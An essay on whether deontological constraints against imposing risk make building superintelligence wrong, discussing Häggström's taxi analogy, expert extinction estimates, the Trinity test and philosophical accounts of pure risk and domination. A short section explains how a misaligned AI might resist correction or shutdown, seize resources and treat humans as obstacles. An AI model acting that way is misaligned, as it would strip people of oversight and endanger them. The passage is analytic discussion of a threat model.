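# Deontological Constraints on Imposing Risk and the Chance of AI Catastrophe

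## The argument that building dangerous AI wrongs everyone

Many people believe it is wrong to kill an innocent person even when the killing would do more good than harm. Philosophers call such a ban a deontological constraint. They agree much less about how these constraints apply to acts that will probably hurt nobody but might kill someone, such as driving or running a nuclear power station. In recent years the same question has come up about artificial intelligence, because some of the people who build the most capable AI systems think a later system could kill everyone.

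Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, with a taxi driver. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives, and a bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström, a mathematical statistician, wrote this in August 2025, when OpenAI was about to release its model GPT-5. Like the driver, Altman had to weigh a benefit, a useful product for many millions of customers, against the chance of something far worse, an AI system able and inclined to take control of the world from humans and perhaps to kill them all.

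The cases differ, and Häggström thinks that every difference counts against Altman. The passenger knows the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable figure for a new AI model. The driver asks for permission, whereas Altman asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives were at stake. The size of the stakes supports Häggström less clearly. Eight billion lives are vastly more than the four in the taxi, but the good that a capable model can do is also vastly more than five minutes. Each person on Earth stakes one life, as each passenger does, and may well get more than five minutes in return. So the argument against Altman depends mostly on the unknown odds and the lack of permission.

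### Constraints, outcomes and two distinctions

People can disagree about why the jump in the taxi case would be wrong. Someone who only weighs outcomes multiplies the value of each good or bad result by its probability, adds these up for each act, and picks the act with the best total. A 1% chance of four deaths comes to 0.04 deaths on average, which is far too much harm to justify saving five minutes. Someone who accepts a deontological constraint can reach the same verdict without this calculation, on the grounds that the driver may not impose this risk on his passengers unless they agree.

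These explanations lead to different conclusions if the errand changes slightly. Suppose the taxi also carries a medicine that will save a stranger's life only if it arrives within five minutes. Jumping now saves one life and causes 0.04 deaths on average, so anyone who weighs only outcomes should tell the driver to go. A believer in the constraint can still hold that the driver must ask the passengers first, and must wait for the bridge if they refuse. Advanced AI is more like this second ride than the first, since its developers hope for enormous benefits. If its expected harms outweighed its expected benefits, people could object to building it without appealing to a constraint.

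In the textbook example, a surgeon could kill one healthy visitor and use the organs to save five patients. Almost everyone thinks the surgeon must not do it, even though it would save more lives. Many who accept the constraint also think it gives way when enough is at stake, perhaps a million lives instead of five, but they disagree about how much is enough.

Most versions of the constraint also rely on a distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Many people judge a man who pushes a swimmer under more severely than one who walks past a drowning swimmer, even if the second man could easily have helped. A further distinction is between harm that the agent intends and harm the agent only foresees. A pilot who bombs a town to break the enemy's morale intends the deaths of its people, while a pilot who bombs an arms factory may foresee that some neighbours will die but would be glad if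 everyone got away. Many people think that enough good can excuse bombing the factory but that the same amount cannot excuse bombing the town.

No AI company intends to kill anyone, so a constraint that covered only intended killing would not apply to these companies. The case against them has to rest on a constraint against doing harm, whether or not the harm is intended. Releasing a system is something a company does, but the system would then do the killing. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground is in a similar position, and he cannot excuse himself by saying that he merely allowed the dog to bite. The comparison would weaken if AI systems became so independent that responsibility for their choices passed to them, as it passes to a grown child. Even then, someone who made a system that he thought might be murderous would deserve serious blame.

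### Why a system might be misaligned

A misaligned system is one whose goals or behaviour differ from what its makers intended in ways that could do harm. The risk arises from how engineers make these systems. They write a learning algorithm, which adjusts a very large network of numbers until the network's outputs score well in training, but they never write the system's goals into it. MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to halt the work, calls AI systems "grown" and not designed in its essay *The Problem*.

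Training can go wrong in two ways. Developers may train for a goal that is harmless in a weak system but disastrous when a very powerful one pursues it without limit, which researchers call outer misalignment. Or training may produce a system that pursues something else that merely happened to score well, which they call inner misalignment. MIRI regards inner misalignment as the deeper difficulty and illustrates it with human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, but it produced creatures who like sugar and fat, tastes that served nutrition well until people invented junk food.

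A wrong goal would matter little if the system were weak or easy to correct. But a system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if nobody switches it off or changes the goal, and if it controls more resources. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goal would therefore have reason to resist correction, and people would be obstacles to it. Engineers usually improve AI by letting it fail and trying again, but MIRI worries that a failure at this level might leave nobody alive to try again.

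None of this shows that catastrophe is likely. MIRI concedes that machine learning is much less random than natural selection, so the example from evolution is better evidence that catastrophe is possible than that it is likely. The argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses humans in every capacity, and the transition to it from current systems. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

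### What the odds might be

Some heads of AI companies have given high estimates of the danger. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has put the chance of doom at around 20%, according to Scribner. Altman has not given a number, but in 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us".

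Researchers inside the companies have recently become more outspoken. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk 2026) quotes the post to attack it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post reported in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which gives no number but warns of "a real risk" that AI development will outrun people's ability to understand or control the results.

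Estimates from the wider field are lower. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues and asked some of them, "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly ..." *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who received this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

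AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey gives reasons to doubt that the result came from worried researchers answering more often than calm ones. The invitation did not mention risk, and the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Still, only 15% of the people invited took part, and self-selected groups can give very different answers. Before a public event at Harvard on the subject, the audience's median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60%.

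Newer surveys have covered other questions. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is a view about policy that a person could hold for many reasons. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which over 4,000 researchers answered an open question about what worried them most. The team concluded that existential risk was not their main worry. That finding is compatible with a median of 5%, because people can think a disaster possible and still worry more about something nearer.

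The figures do not all describe the same event. Hubinger meant the death of all humans within ten years, Amodei meant a catastrophe for civilisation, and the survey question included permanent disempowerment and set no deadline. A ban on killing covers only the outcomes in which people die, so a critic who uses the survey's 5% overstates the chance of killing. This matters less if permanently taking control from humanity breaches a comparable constraint. The survey figure also covers every developer and every route to disaster, and each company contributes only part of that risk.

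Nobody has a reliable method for estimating any of these probabilities. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said he thought the risk was above 50%. In August 2026 he put it at 10–20%, and in the same interview he described such numbers as "just making a wild guess". Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, says 99.99%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. AI Impacts sees little reason to treat its respondents' forecasts as highly reliable, and Shendruk objects that a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement.

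The lack of a measured risk does not entitle the companies to ignore the danger. A taxi driver who has no idea whether his car can clear the gap is in no better position to jump than one who knows that the risk is 1%. Häggström argues that developers must show convincingly, before release, that the risk is small. Developers can fairly reply that their critics have no measurement either and so cannot simply assert that the risk is large. LeCun could consistently make this reply, but it is hardly open to a chief executive who has himself put the risk at 10% or more, because by his own estimate he is taking part in something far more dangerous than the jump.

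### The Trinity test

People have once before gone ahead with something they thought had a small chance of ending life on Earth. As the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, neared its first test, some of its physicists wondered whether the explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. The consensus was that it probably could not. Because so much was at stake, three of them, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, studied the problem more closely. They found ignition very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work highly desirable because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". The test, code-named Trinity, took place in July 1945. The atmosphere did not ignite, and physicists now know that it could not have done.

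Häggström says the leaders pressed on despite that closing caution, but the report he cites is from 1946, a year after the explosion. Still, if the physicists wanted more work in 1946, the leaders can hardly have had firmer assurance in 1945. So his main point holds: the leaders went ahead without knowing that the test was safe for the world.

He finds the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 release of GPT-4. The company released the model after writing that it was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks".

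The false alarm at Trinity offers little reassurance, because a single good outcome is weak evidence of safety. A driver who makes a jump with a 1% risk of crashing lands safely 99 times in 100. The physicists' question also had a definite answer in the physics of nuclear reactions, which they could work towards by calculation, whereas AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what goals a future system will have.

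### The argument in six premises

With these pieces in place, the case against building superintelligence runs as follows.

1. It is wrong to kill people without their consent, even for the sake of a greater good.
2. This ban extends to acts that impose a large enough chance of killing.
3. Building superintelligence by present methods imposes such a chance on everyone.
4. The expected good does not justify imposing it.
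5. The people at risk have not consented.
6. Nobody could compensate them.

Therefore, building superintelligence by present methods is wrong, and it wrongs everyone whom it puts at risk.

Premises 1 and 2 set out the ban, and premise 3 applies it to AI. The last three rule out the usual excuses for a dangerous act, so refuting any one of them would give the companies the beginnings of a defence. Häggström reaches a similar verdict, that the present race is "morally impermissible", but partly by counting expected deaths. The six premises don't rely on that count, so they may still hold for someone who is convinced that the expected benefits are larger. But they do depend on a constraint that many philosophers reject, and on extending it from killing to imposing risk.

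Premise 3 is limited to "present methods." If researchers learned to check what goals a system has, the chance of catastrophe might fall low enough to make the premise false, and the argument would no longer count against building superintelligence. So it supports waiting, but not giving up the technology permanently.

Another objection to premise 3 is that someone else will build the system anyway. Häggström lists this among the companies' motives, along with each company's belief that it would build the system more safely, and he notes that an explanation is not automatically an excuse. The excuse is strong if we judge acts by their outcomes. If a rival would release an equally dangerous system next month, holding back does little to lower anyone's chance of dying, and may raise it if the rival is more careless. The excuse should be weaker against a constraint, since the surgeon may not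 kill the visitor just because a colleague is about to. But the surgeon's case involves a certain death at one person's hands, whereas imposing a risk means raising someone's chance of harm. A company that could show that its work left everyone's chances unchanged would therefore have an answer to premise 3 that the surgeon does not have. No company has shown this, and it would be hard to do, because each new entrant gives the others a reason to hurry.

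Philosophers have the most to say about premise 2. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and no catastrophe followed. If the ban on killing also covers imposing a risk of death, the release may have wronged eight billion people, even though it killed none of them and almost none of them noticed.

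## What is wrong with a risk that never turns into harm

An ordinary near miss raises the same question as GPT-5, without the dispute about the odds. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe describes a driver, Beth, who drinks too much, sets off for home and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian on the pavement. Adam never notices her, and his evening is unaffected. Nearly everyone thinks Beth acted badly. It is harder to say whether she wronged Adam, so that he in particular has a complaint against her, and harder still to say whether she harmed him.

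Beth imposed what the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called a pure risk on Adam, meaning a risk that never turns into harm. If Beth did not wrong him, premise 2 of the argument is doubtful, because the ban on killing may then cover only the systems that actually kill.

Adam could not sue Beth for negligence, because a negligence claim requires actual damage, even if the risk was foreseeable and unreasonable. In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Perry (2023) count this rule among the most fundamental in negligence law, though they want to change it. The rule does not settle whether it was wrong to impose the risk, and the police can arrest Beth for drunk driving whether or not she hits anyone.

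### Is the risk itself a harm?

The easiest way to show that Beth wronged Adam would be to show that she harmed him. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, points out that harm already helps to explain what the state may forbid, how strong a person's rights are and how much force people may use in defence. If risk were a harm, these explanations would apply to Beth's case too. Bowen thinks risk is not a harm, but several writers have argued that it is. They generally understand harm as a setback to someone's interests, but they disagree about which interest Beth set back.

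Claire Finkelstein, a legal theorist, thinks that risk sets back our interest in having our preferences satisfied. People prefer not to be at risk, so anyone who puts them at risk makes their lives go worse. Bowen replies with the example of Dan, who wants snow in the mountains so that he can ski. The snow falls, but Dan never goes. The snow seems to have done him no good, because he wanted it only for skiing. Adam's wish not to be at risk looks similar, since he has it because he does not want to be hit, and nothing hit him. Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends the view that unwanted risks can harm, while admitting that it is widely unpopular. One could defend it by saying that some people mind being at risk for its own sake. But then Beth would harm only the pedestrians who feel that way, and her driving seems just as wrong whichever pedestrian she passes.

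The legal philosopher John Oberdiek appeals to autonomy, which he thinks requires a good range of safe options. Someone who lays a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even if nobody ever walks there. Beth did something similar to Adam, who would have died if he had stepped off the kerb at the wrong moment.

Kenneth Simons, who reviewed Oberdiek's book for Jotwell, doubts that lost options are what matters. Suppose a surgeon accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient, and it could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does. No choice is now more dangerous than any other, yet the surgeon has put the patient in danger. A catastrophe caused by AI would be similar, because nobody could avoid it by staying at home. Oberdiek could answer that every option has become less safe, but then the complaint about options seems to just restate the complaint about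 the risk of death.

*When the Risk of Harm Harms* (Placani 2017) argues that imposing a risk on someone can damage their dignity. In one example, a woman aims a gun at her mother, but a passing car blocks the shot. Placani argues that the mother is still worse off, because her daughter has made her a target and so denied her equal moral worth. This explanation applies even to a victim in a coma, who has few options to lose. Placani defends it only for risks that someone imposes in order to cause harm, and leaves open which careless risks also damage dignity. Beth was not trying to harm Adam, and no AI company is trying to harm anyone, though gambling with people's lives may also be disrespectful. Bowen objects that exposing people to risk is disrespectful because we already owe it to them not to, so the disrespect cannot explain why we owe it.

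### Empty guns and the Trinity test

Rowe objects to all three accounts. He imagines Beth pointing a revolver at Adam, who has not seen her. She reasonably believes that one of the six chambers holds a bullet, but it holds a blank. On her evidence the chance of killing Adam is one in six, but the actual chance is zero. The risk exists only in Beth's beliefs, which cannot set back Adam's interests.

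It might help to count only objective chances, which do not depend on what anyone believes. Rowe therefore changes the case so that Beth builds a machine that tumbles twenty lottery balls and fires a gun at Adam if number 13 comes out. Suppose someone looking after Adam's interests could predict the draw perfectly and knew that 13 would not come out. They would pay nothing to remove the risk, because it will not affect him.

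The Trinity test was a real case much like pulling the trigger of a gun that turns out to be empty. On the evidence available in July 1945, there was some risk that the test would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth, but this was in fact impossible. If the test wronged people by exposing them to that risk, it did so without any objective chance of killing them that way.

AI is closer to Trinity than to drunk driving in this respect. As Placani and Broadhead explain in *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations*, objective accounts of risk usually rely on how often something happens across many similar cases, which makes it hard to give a probability for a unique event. There are accident statistics for drunk driving but none for human extinction, so when Evan Hubinger gives extinction a probability, he is reporting how strongly he believes it will happen. Even if that belief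 is well founded, it has no effect on a farmer who has never heard of Anthropic.

Because Oberdiek defines risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have, he can reply that losing safe options makes a person worse off even if they never notice the loss, much as a deception they never discover may. Rowe answers that a trap actually makes a path dangerous, whereas a mistaken belief that there is a trap leaves the path as safe as before. That seems right, and it makes harm a poor basis for the case against the AI companies. But Rowe thinks that Beth clearly wrongs Adam in the revolver case, even though the gun could not have hurt him, so a risk can wrong people without harming them.

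### Harm through fear

Finding out about a risk can harm the person who was exposed to it. In Bowen's version of the roulette case, someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping housemate and confesses the next morning. The housemate may be frightened, buy a lock or move out. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, argues that pure risk is harmful only through effects such as distress, and only in a narrow range of cases.

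People who lie awake worrying about AI therefore have a genuine grievance. But a theory that stopped there would perversely imply that a company would harm more people by publishing an honest estimate of the danger than by keeping it secret, and that Adam, who noticed nothing, would have no complaint. Maheshwari can accept this, because she does not think harm is the general explanation of what is wrong with pure risk.

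### What Hurd and Perry deny

Placani presents two legal philosophers, Heidi Hurd and Stephen Perry (a different Perry from the critic of negligence law), as the leading opponents of the idea that risk is a harm, though they deny different things. Hurd denies that a risk can be a wrong. In a sentence Placani quotes, she argues that "to risk is to risk a wrong", so the wrong must be something other than the risking, or the explanation is circular. If Beth's driving is wrong because she might commit a wrong, that wrong must be something other than the driving.

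Perry denies that a risk can be a harm. He thinks harm means damage to a person's core interests, such as life, health, dignity and freedom of movement. People also have a secondary interest in not being put at risk, which he thinks they have because they have these core interests. But he still accepts a right not to be exposed to risk, as Maheshwari (2024) notes in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*. So he can agree that Beth wronged Adam, and his view doesn't contradict premise 2.

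Hurd's view is a threat, but her argument looks weak. Placani replies that running Adam over and gambling with his life are separate wrongs, and only the second happened. Nobody thinks it circular to say that attempted murder is wrong because murder is. A sceptic could object that the wrongs will multiply, because if driving drunk wrongs Adam, then so does drinking when one might drive, or going to a party where one might drink. But each step back makes Adam's death less likely, so the wrong soon becomes too small to matter.

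Hurd makes a better point about the law in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law* (2003). George Fletcher, a legal scholar, had argued that people should pay for harm when they cause it by imposing greater risks on others than others impose on them. Hurd replies that if the unfairness lies in the risk, the harm becomes irrelevant. A man who keeps an ocelot, a kind of wildcat, would owe his neighbours something from the day he brought it home, before it had hurt anyone. She rightly says that courts do not work like this, but his neighbours could still have a moral complaint before the ocelot gets out.

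### Domination and the self-driving cars

In December 2018 some residents of Chandler, Arizona, were slashing the tyres of Google's self-driving cars and throwing rocks and pointing guns at them. One of the cars had nearly hit the ten-year-old son of a Mr O'Polka, who told the *New York Times*, "I do not want to be their real-world mistake." His wife complained that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to take part in the test. The cars never injured the family, although another company's experimental car killed a woman in nearby Tempe.

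In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) agree with the O'Polkas that the wrong lay in someone else deciding how safe their street would be without giving them a say.

Maheshwari and Nyholm draw on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy, and especially on the work of Philip Pettit. Republicans ask us to imagine an enslaved man whose kind master never interferes with him and probably never will. The man is still not free, because everything he does depends on the master's goodwill. This is domination, in which one person can interfere in another's choices and the other has no control over whether they do. Pettit adds that the powerful person can interfere at will and with impunity.

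Maheshwari and Nyholm list three features of risks that dominate people. There is usually a difference in power, although two drunk drivers on the same road can dominate each other. The people at risk are dependent, meaning they cannot easily get away. A swimming coach also exposes swimmers to some risk, but they can find another coach. The power is also arbitrary, because the people at risk do not control how others use it. Companies had moved their tests to Arizona from states such as California to avoid stricter rules, and no law required them to consult the residents.

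An obvious objection is that this covers far too much. People who play frisbee in a park or drive carefully to work expose others to a slight risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that such acts may involve a little domination but that their benefits often outweigh it, whereas the benefits that the O'Polkas might eventually get from self-driving cars do not. This reply allows frisbee in the park, but AI companies can also use it to argue that curing diseases outweighs a good deal of domination. Maheshwari and Nyholm offer no way of measuring when it does.

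The account also seems to cover too little. Babies and pets can be at risk, but Pettit's idea of freedom applies to adults. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that risks to babies may be wrong for another reason, such as a failure of care. That is sensible, but it means that domination can't fully explain what is wrong with a risk that falls on every child in the world.

### A few companies and everyone else

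Maheshwari and Nyholm do not discuss AI companies, but their account fits such companies well in some ways. Power is very unequal, and people's dependence on the companies is about as complete as it could be. A resident of Chandler could move to another town, but nobody can move out of reach of a system that might kill everyone. When an employer exposes its staff to danger, the risk may merely reflect a relationship that already existed, but a farmer who has never dealt with OpenAI comes under its power only because of what OpenAI can build.

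It is less clear whether the companies' power is arbitrary. Courts and governments limit what they can do, and Maheshwari and Nyholm say that arbitrariness comes in degrees. The answer depends on whether the people at risk have any control over these checks. A company's own safety policy does not help much, because the company can change it. Even a sincere policy is like the master's kindness, which makes interference less likely but leaves the decision with him.

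The companies could also deny that they would be acting with impunity, since a catastrophe would kill their own executives. But a captain who gambles with his ship has his passengers at his mercy even if he would drown with them, because they have no way to make him answer to them before he gambles.

On this account, it also matters less that a rival would build the same system anyway, just as a man with two masters is not made freer by the fact that either would have given the order if the other had not.

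Suppose a company proves that its next system has only a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone, and releases it without asking anybody. The republican complaint still applies, because it doesn't depend on the risk being large. Now suppose a system with a 5% chance of killing everyone is released by a body that everyone at risk can overrule. The domination account seems to imply that people have less to complain of in this second case, although they are fifty million times more likely to die. If the size of the risk matters, as premise 2 implies, domination can't be all that is wrong with imposing risk.

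A company that could build a deadly AI system dominates us even if it decides not to build it, just as a kind master dominates his slave even on days when he leaves him alone. Maheshwari and Nyholm say that money alone does not end domination, and they suggest giving the people at risk a say in the decision and ways to challenge it. So their account supports taking the decision away from the companies more clearly than it supports any particular decision. Whether billions of people could consent to such a risk is a separate problem.

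### Explaining the risk by the killing

It was wrong of Beth to drive home drunk, and the natural explanation is that she could have killed somebody. In a 2024 paper, Maheshwari similarly argues that when it is wrong to risk killing someone, it is wrong because killing is wrong, even if nobody dies. This would explain why the wrong grows with the harm, so that a one-in-six chance of killing Adam is much worse than a one-in-six chance of bruising him. She thinks other explanations, including domination, can also be true.

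Thomson had already raised the main difficulty. If I play Russian roulette on you and the chamber is empty, I have not harmed you, so there is no fact that I harmed you to explain why I acted wrongly. Maheshwari answers that the explanation is a general fact, such as "killing is wrong", which is true whether or not the gun goes off, and that Thomson was looking for a particular fact, such as "Bill killed Joe", which exists only if Bill kills Joe. Even if the gun does not go off, Bill's act resembles a failed attempt, since in other circumstances it would have become a killing.

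This also applies to guns that cannot fire. Maheshwari says that a player who does not know his gun is fake acts wrongly for the same reason as a player with a real one. The leaders of the Manhattan Project could be in the same position, if the small chance they could not rule out was large enough to count.

Tom Parr and Adam Slavny propose a similar account, on which risking an act is wrong because it raises the chance that the features that would make the act wrong will be present. Maheshwari objects that some of these features are already present. If Bill intends to kill Joe, he already has that intention when he pulls the trigger, whatever happens next. She also suspects that Parr and Slavny are only describing what a risk is.

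A sceptic could raise a similar objection to her own account. She accepts that there is a real difference between people who try to kill, who aim at a death, and people who merely risk killing, who may hope that nobody dies. The sceptic could ask why a rule against killing should apply to the second group. Her principle explains what makes it wrong to risk killing someone in the cases where it is wrong, but it does not identify those cases. She agrees that driving to work can be permissible although it might kill someone, and a rule against every such risk would forbid nearly everything people do.

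So Maheshwari explains how premise 2 could be true but does not prove it. Her account still suits the argument best, because premise 1 is about killing and she explains how a ban on killing could apply to a company whose system has killed nobody. The support for thinking it does apply comes mostly from examples like Russian roulette. Anyone who thinks the sleeper has a complaint against his housemate should think that people could have one against an AI company, if the chance of killing them is large enough.

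### When nothing happens, and when everyone dies

Suppose a company builds a system with a serious chance of killing everyone. The accounts disagree about this case much more if the catastrophe never happens than if it does.

| View of risk | Nothing happens | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is itself a harm | The company harmed everyone. | The company killed everyone, and the earlier harm may no longer count separately. |
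| Risk harms only through its effects | The company harmed those who lived in fear. | The company killed everyone, having frightened some of them first. |
| Risk can never be a wrong (Hurd) | The company wronged nobody by taking the risk. | The company wronged everyone by killing them. |
| Risk can be a wrong but never a harm (Perry) | The company may have wronged everyone, but it harmed nobody. | The company wronged and harmed everyone. |
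| Risk can be domination | The company wronged people by deciding for them, and may do so again. | Killing everyone was a further wrong. |
| The wrong of killing explains the wrong of risking | The company wronged everyone if the chance was large enough. | The company did what the ban on killing forbids. |

If risk is itself a harm, it is hard to say how much total harm a person suffers when the risked harm occurs. Bowen imagines one person with a 50% chance of an electric shock and another with a 25% chance of the same shock. Suppose the shock is a harm of 100 and the risks are harms of 50 and 25. If both people get the shock, the totals are 150 and 125, although they seem to have suffered equally. Finkelstein and Placani reply that the shock absorbs the earlier harm, so both totals are 100. But then, Bowen points out, the same shock made the first person worse off by only 50 and the second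 by 75.

Suppose one company destroys the world by taking a 1% risk and another does so by taking a 20% risk. Everyone dies in both cases, so it would be strange to say that the second company harmed its victims more. But it did act worse, and we can say so if we think that taking a risk with people's lives can wrong them without being an extra harm.

On Hurd's view, a company that risks human extinction does not wrong people by imposing the risk. It wrongs them only when the catastrophe kills them, and then no victim is left to complain. Negligence law has the same gap, since a court that waits for the damage will never hear the case. Hurd's view is still coherent, because a murdered hermit has been wronged even if nobody is left to complain for him, and the same would be true of all of humanity. If the catastrophe were a permanent loss of control instead of extinction, survivors could complain,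 though perhaps none of them would have the power to do anything about it.

The sleeping housemate seems to have a complaint as soon as the trigger is pulled, before anyone has checked whether the chamber was empty. This is a reason to believe that people can have a complaint about a risk before it causes harm. It would also be useful if they did, because they could complain while they were still alive, but that is no reason to believe it.

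## Why a ban on every risk forbids ordinary life

If a one-in-six chance of death wrongs the sleeping housemate, smaller chances may wrong people too. Someone who lights a gas stove could blow up the flat next door. A pilot could crash into a village, and a careful driver could hit a child who runs into the road. All three expose other people to some chance of death, usually without asking, and hardly anyone thinks they act wrongly. Premise 2 excludes their acts only if the chance of death is not "large enough", and the argument so far does not include a threshold.

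Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asked how small the chance of a harm must be before imposing it no longer violates the victim's rights. He considered multiplying the size of the harm by its probability and counting the act as a violation only if the result reaches some threshold. But the natural-rights tradition he was discussing sets no threshold for harms that are certain, and holds that stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. Suppose we set the threshold at a penny and price a life at ten million dollars. A one-in-a-billion chance of death then comes to exactly a penny, so imposing it is a violation. Making toast carries a risk not far from that size, since the toaster could start a fire that kills a neighbour. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, puts that risk on the order of one in billions.

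Nozick suspected that the question was badly framed. In a footnote, he wrote that if we treat probability as a continuum from 0 to 1 and ask where to draw the line, any answer other than 0 or 1 will seem arbitrary. A line at 0 forbids every risk, and a line at 1 forbids only certain harm.

### Banning every risk, or only certain harm

Nearly everything people do puts somebody else at some risk, so a right against all risk would forbid nearly everything. This is known as the paralysis problem, and it is central to Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff's 2012 survey of the literature on imposing risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007), so strict a right would make human society impossible. It would also burden people who might never cause harm. Nozick discusses a man with epilepsy who might drive all his life without hurting anyone. Banning him from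 driving would certainly burden him but might not protect anyone.

The philosopher David McCarthy defends a right against every risk, but replies that infringing a right is sometimes permissible. If I will die without a drug and you have a large stock of it, I may take some without your permission, even though you have a right to it. He thinks the toast-maker likewise infringes his neighbour's right, but permissibly, because his reasons outweigh the burden on the neighbour. Smith objects that people usually make toast only because they like it. A right that can be outweighed by such a minor reason is hardly worth having, and it would give people very little basis for objecting to the risks imposed by an AI company that promises to cure diseases.

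A ban only on certain harm fails too, because almost nothing is certain. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines checking a revolver and finding it empty. You would say you know it is unloaded, but if someone then pointed it at your head and asked to pull the trigger, you could reasonably refuse because you might have made a mistake. There is also room for doubt about whether a loaded gun will fire, since it could jam, and a man who shot at someone across a field could plead that he might have missed. Such a ban would even allow Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of doom from AI at 99.99%, to build a superintelligence.

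MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) reach a similar result in *The Paralysis Argument* without relying on any foreseeable danger. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different person is born and goes on to affect many others. Over the centuries, your shopping trip may cause thousands of deaths in road accidents and prevent about as many. Someone who weighs only outcomes can let these cancel out, but someone who thinks that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to benefit people seems obliged to do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this absurd. They think the best way to avoid this conclusion is to work hard at improving the distant future, which is much more than most believers in constraints think morality demands. The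 argument gives AI companies no special excuse, because it concerns harms that nobody can foresee, and some of the people who run these companies have described the harm they fear.

In the same footnote, Nozick suggested that a theory might sort risky acts by something other than probability, and so forbid one act while permitting another with a greater expected harm. In 1974 he thought that nobody had produced a satisfactory theory of this kind, though several philosophers have tried since.

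### A fair exchange of risks

Driving seems acceptable partly because the people it endangers may drive as well. Nozick reports a suggestion by the legal philosopher Charles Fried that people would agree to pool the normal risks of death. Each person gains the right to endanger others a little in pursuit of his own ends, and in return lets them do the same to him. Nozick points out that this is unfair to children, who may die from other people's risks before they have benefited much from the pool.

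Sven Ove Hansson proposes a wider exchange, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He holds that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that the right gives way when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. People can exchange different types of risk, and can also exchange risks for benefits. A woman who never drives still eats food that lorries bring, can call an ambulance, and puts her neighbours at some risk with her own stove. A particular lorry passing her door may not benefit her, but she is better off living in a society with lorries.

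*Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, explains that Hansson's account lies between two principles that both look attractive. Under the collectivist principle, a risk to one person is acceptable if the benefits outweigh it, whoever receives them, so a society could endanger a few people to benefit many. Under the individualist principle, only benefits to the person at risk count, so one resident could block a factory that everyone else needs. Hansson also requires that the person at risk benefit, but allows the benefit to come from the system as a whole instead of from each act.

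Superintelligence does not fit the simplest version of this exchange. Nothing a farmer does exposes Dario Amodei to a 10% chance of death in return. The AI companies do endanger one another, but most of humanity takes no part in that exchange. Reciprocity would also mean other people could claim the same permission. A world that let every rich firm and every government take a 10% chance of killing everyone would probably not last long, whereas a country can let every competent adult drive and still be a decent place to live.

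The companies could reply that benefits such as new medicines and cheaper goods compensate for the risk, and Hansson's account allows for this. They could also claim that the risk of extinction is unusually fair, since their own executives face it as much as anyone, whereas pollution usually affects the people who live nearby. But Hansson asks for a fair system, and fairness also depends on who gets the benefits. A company would have to show that superintelligence could cure diseases and that there is already an arrangement, not just a promise to share the gains later, through which the cures would reach the farmer.

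Timing makes the exchange worse for the farmer. Most people who die in road accidents have already benefited from roads for years. If a misaligned system killed everyone soon after its release, the farmer would have received almost none of the benefits that were supposed to compensate for the risk. Children would do worst, as they do in Fried's pool. A company could still argue that the benefits are large enough to make the gamble worthwhile for each person, but that depends on the odds and on what each person stands to gain.

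### Counting the agent's rights too

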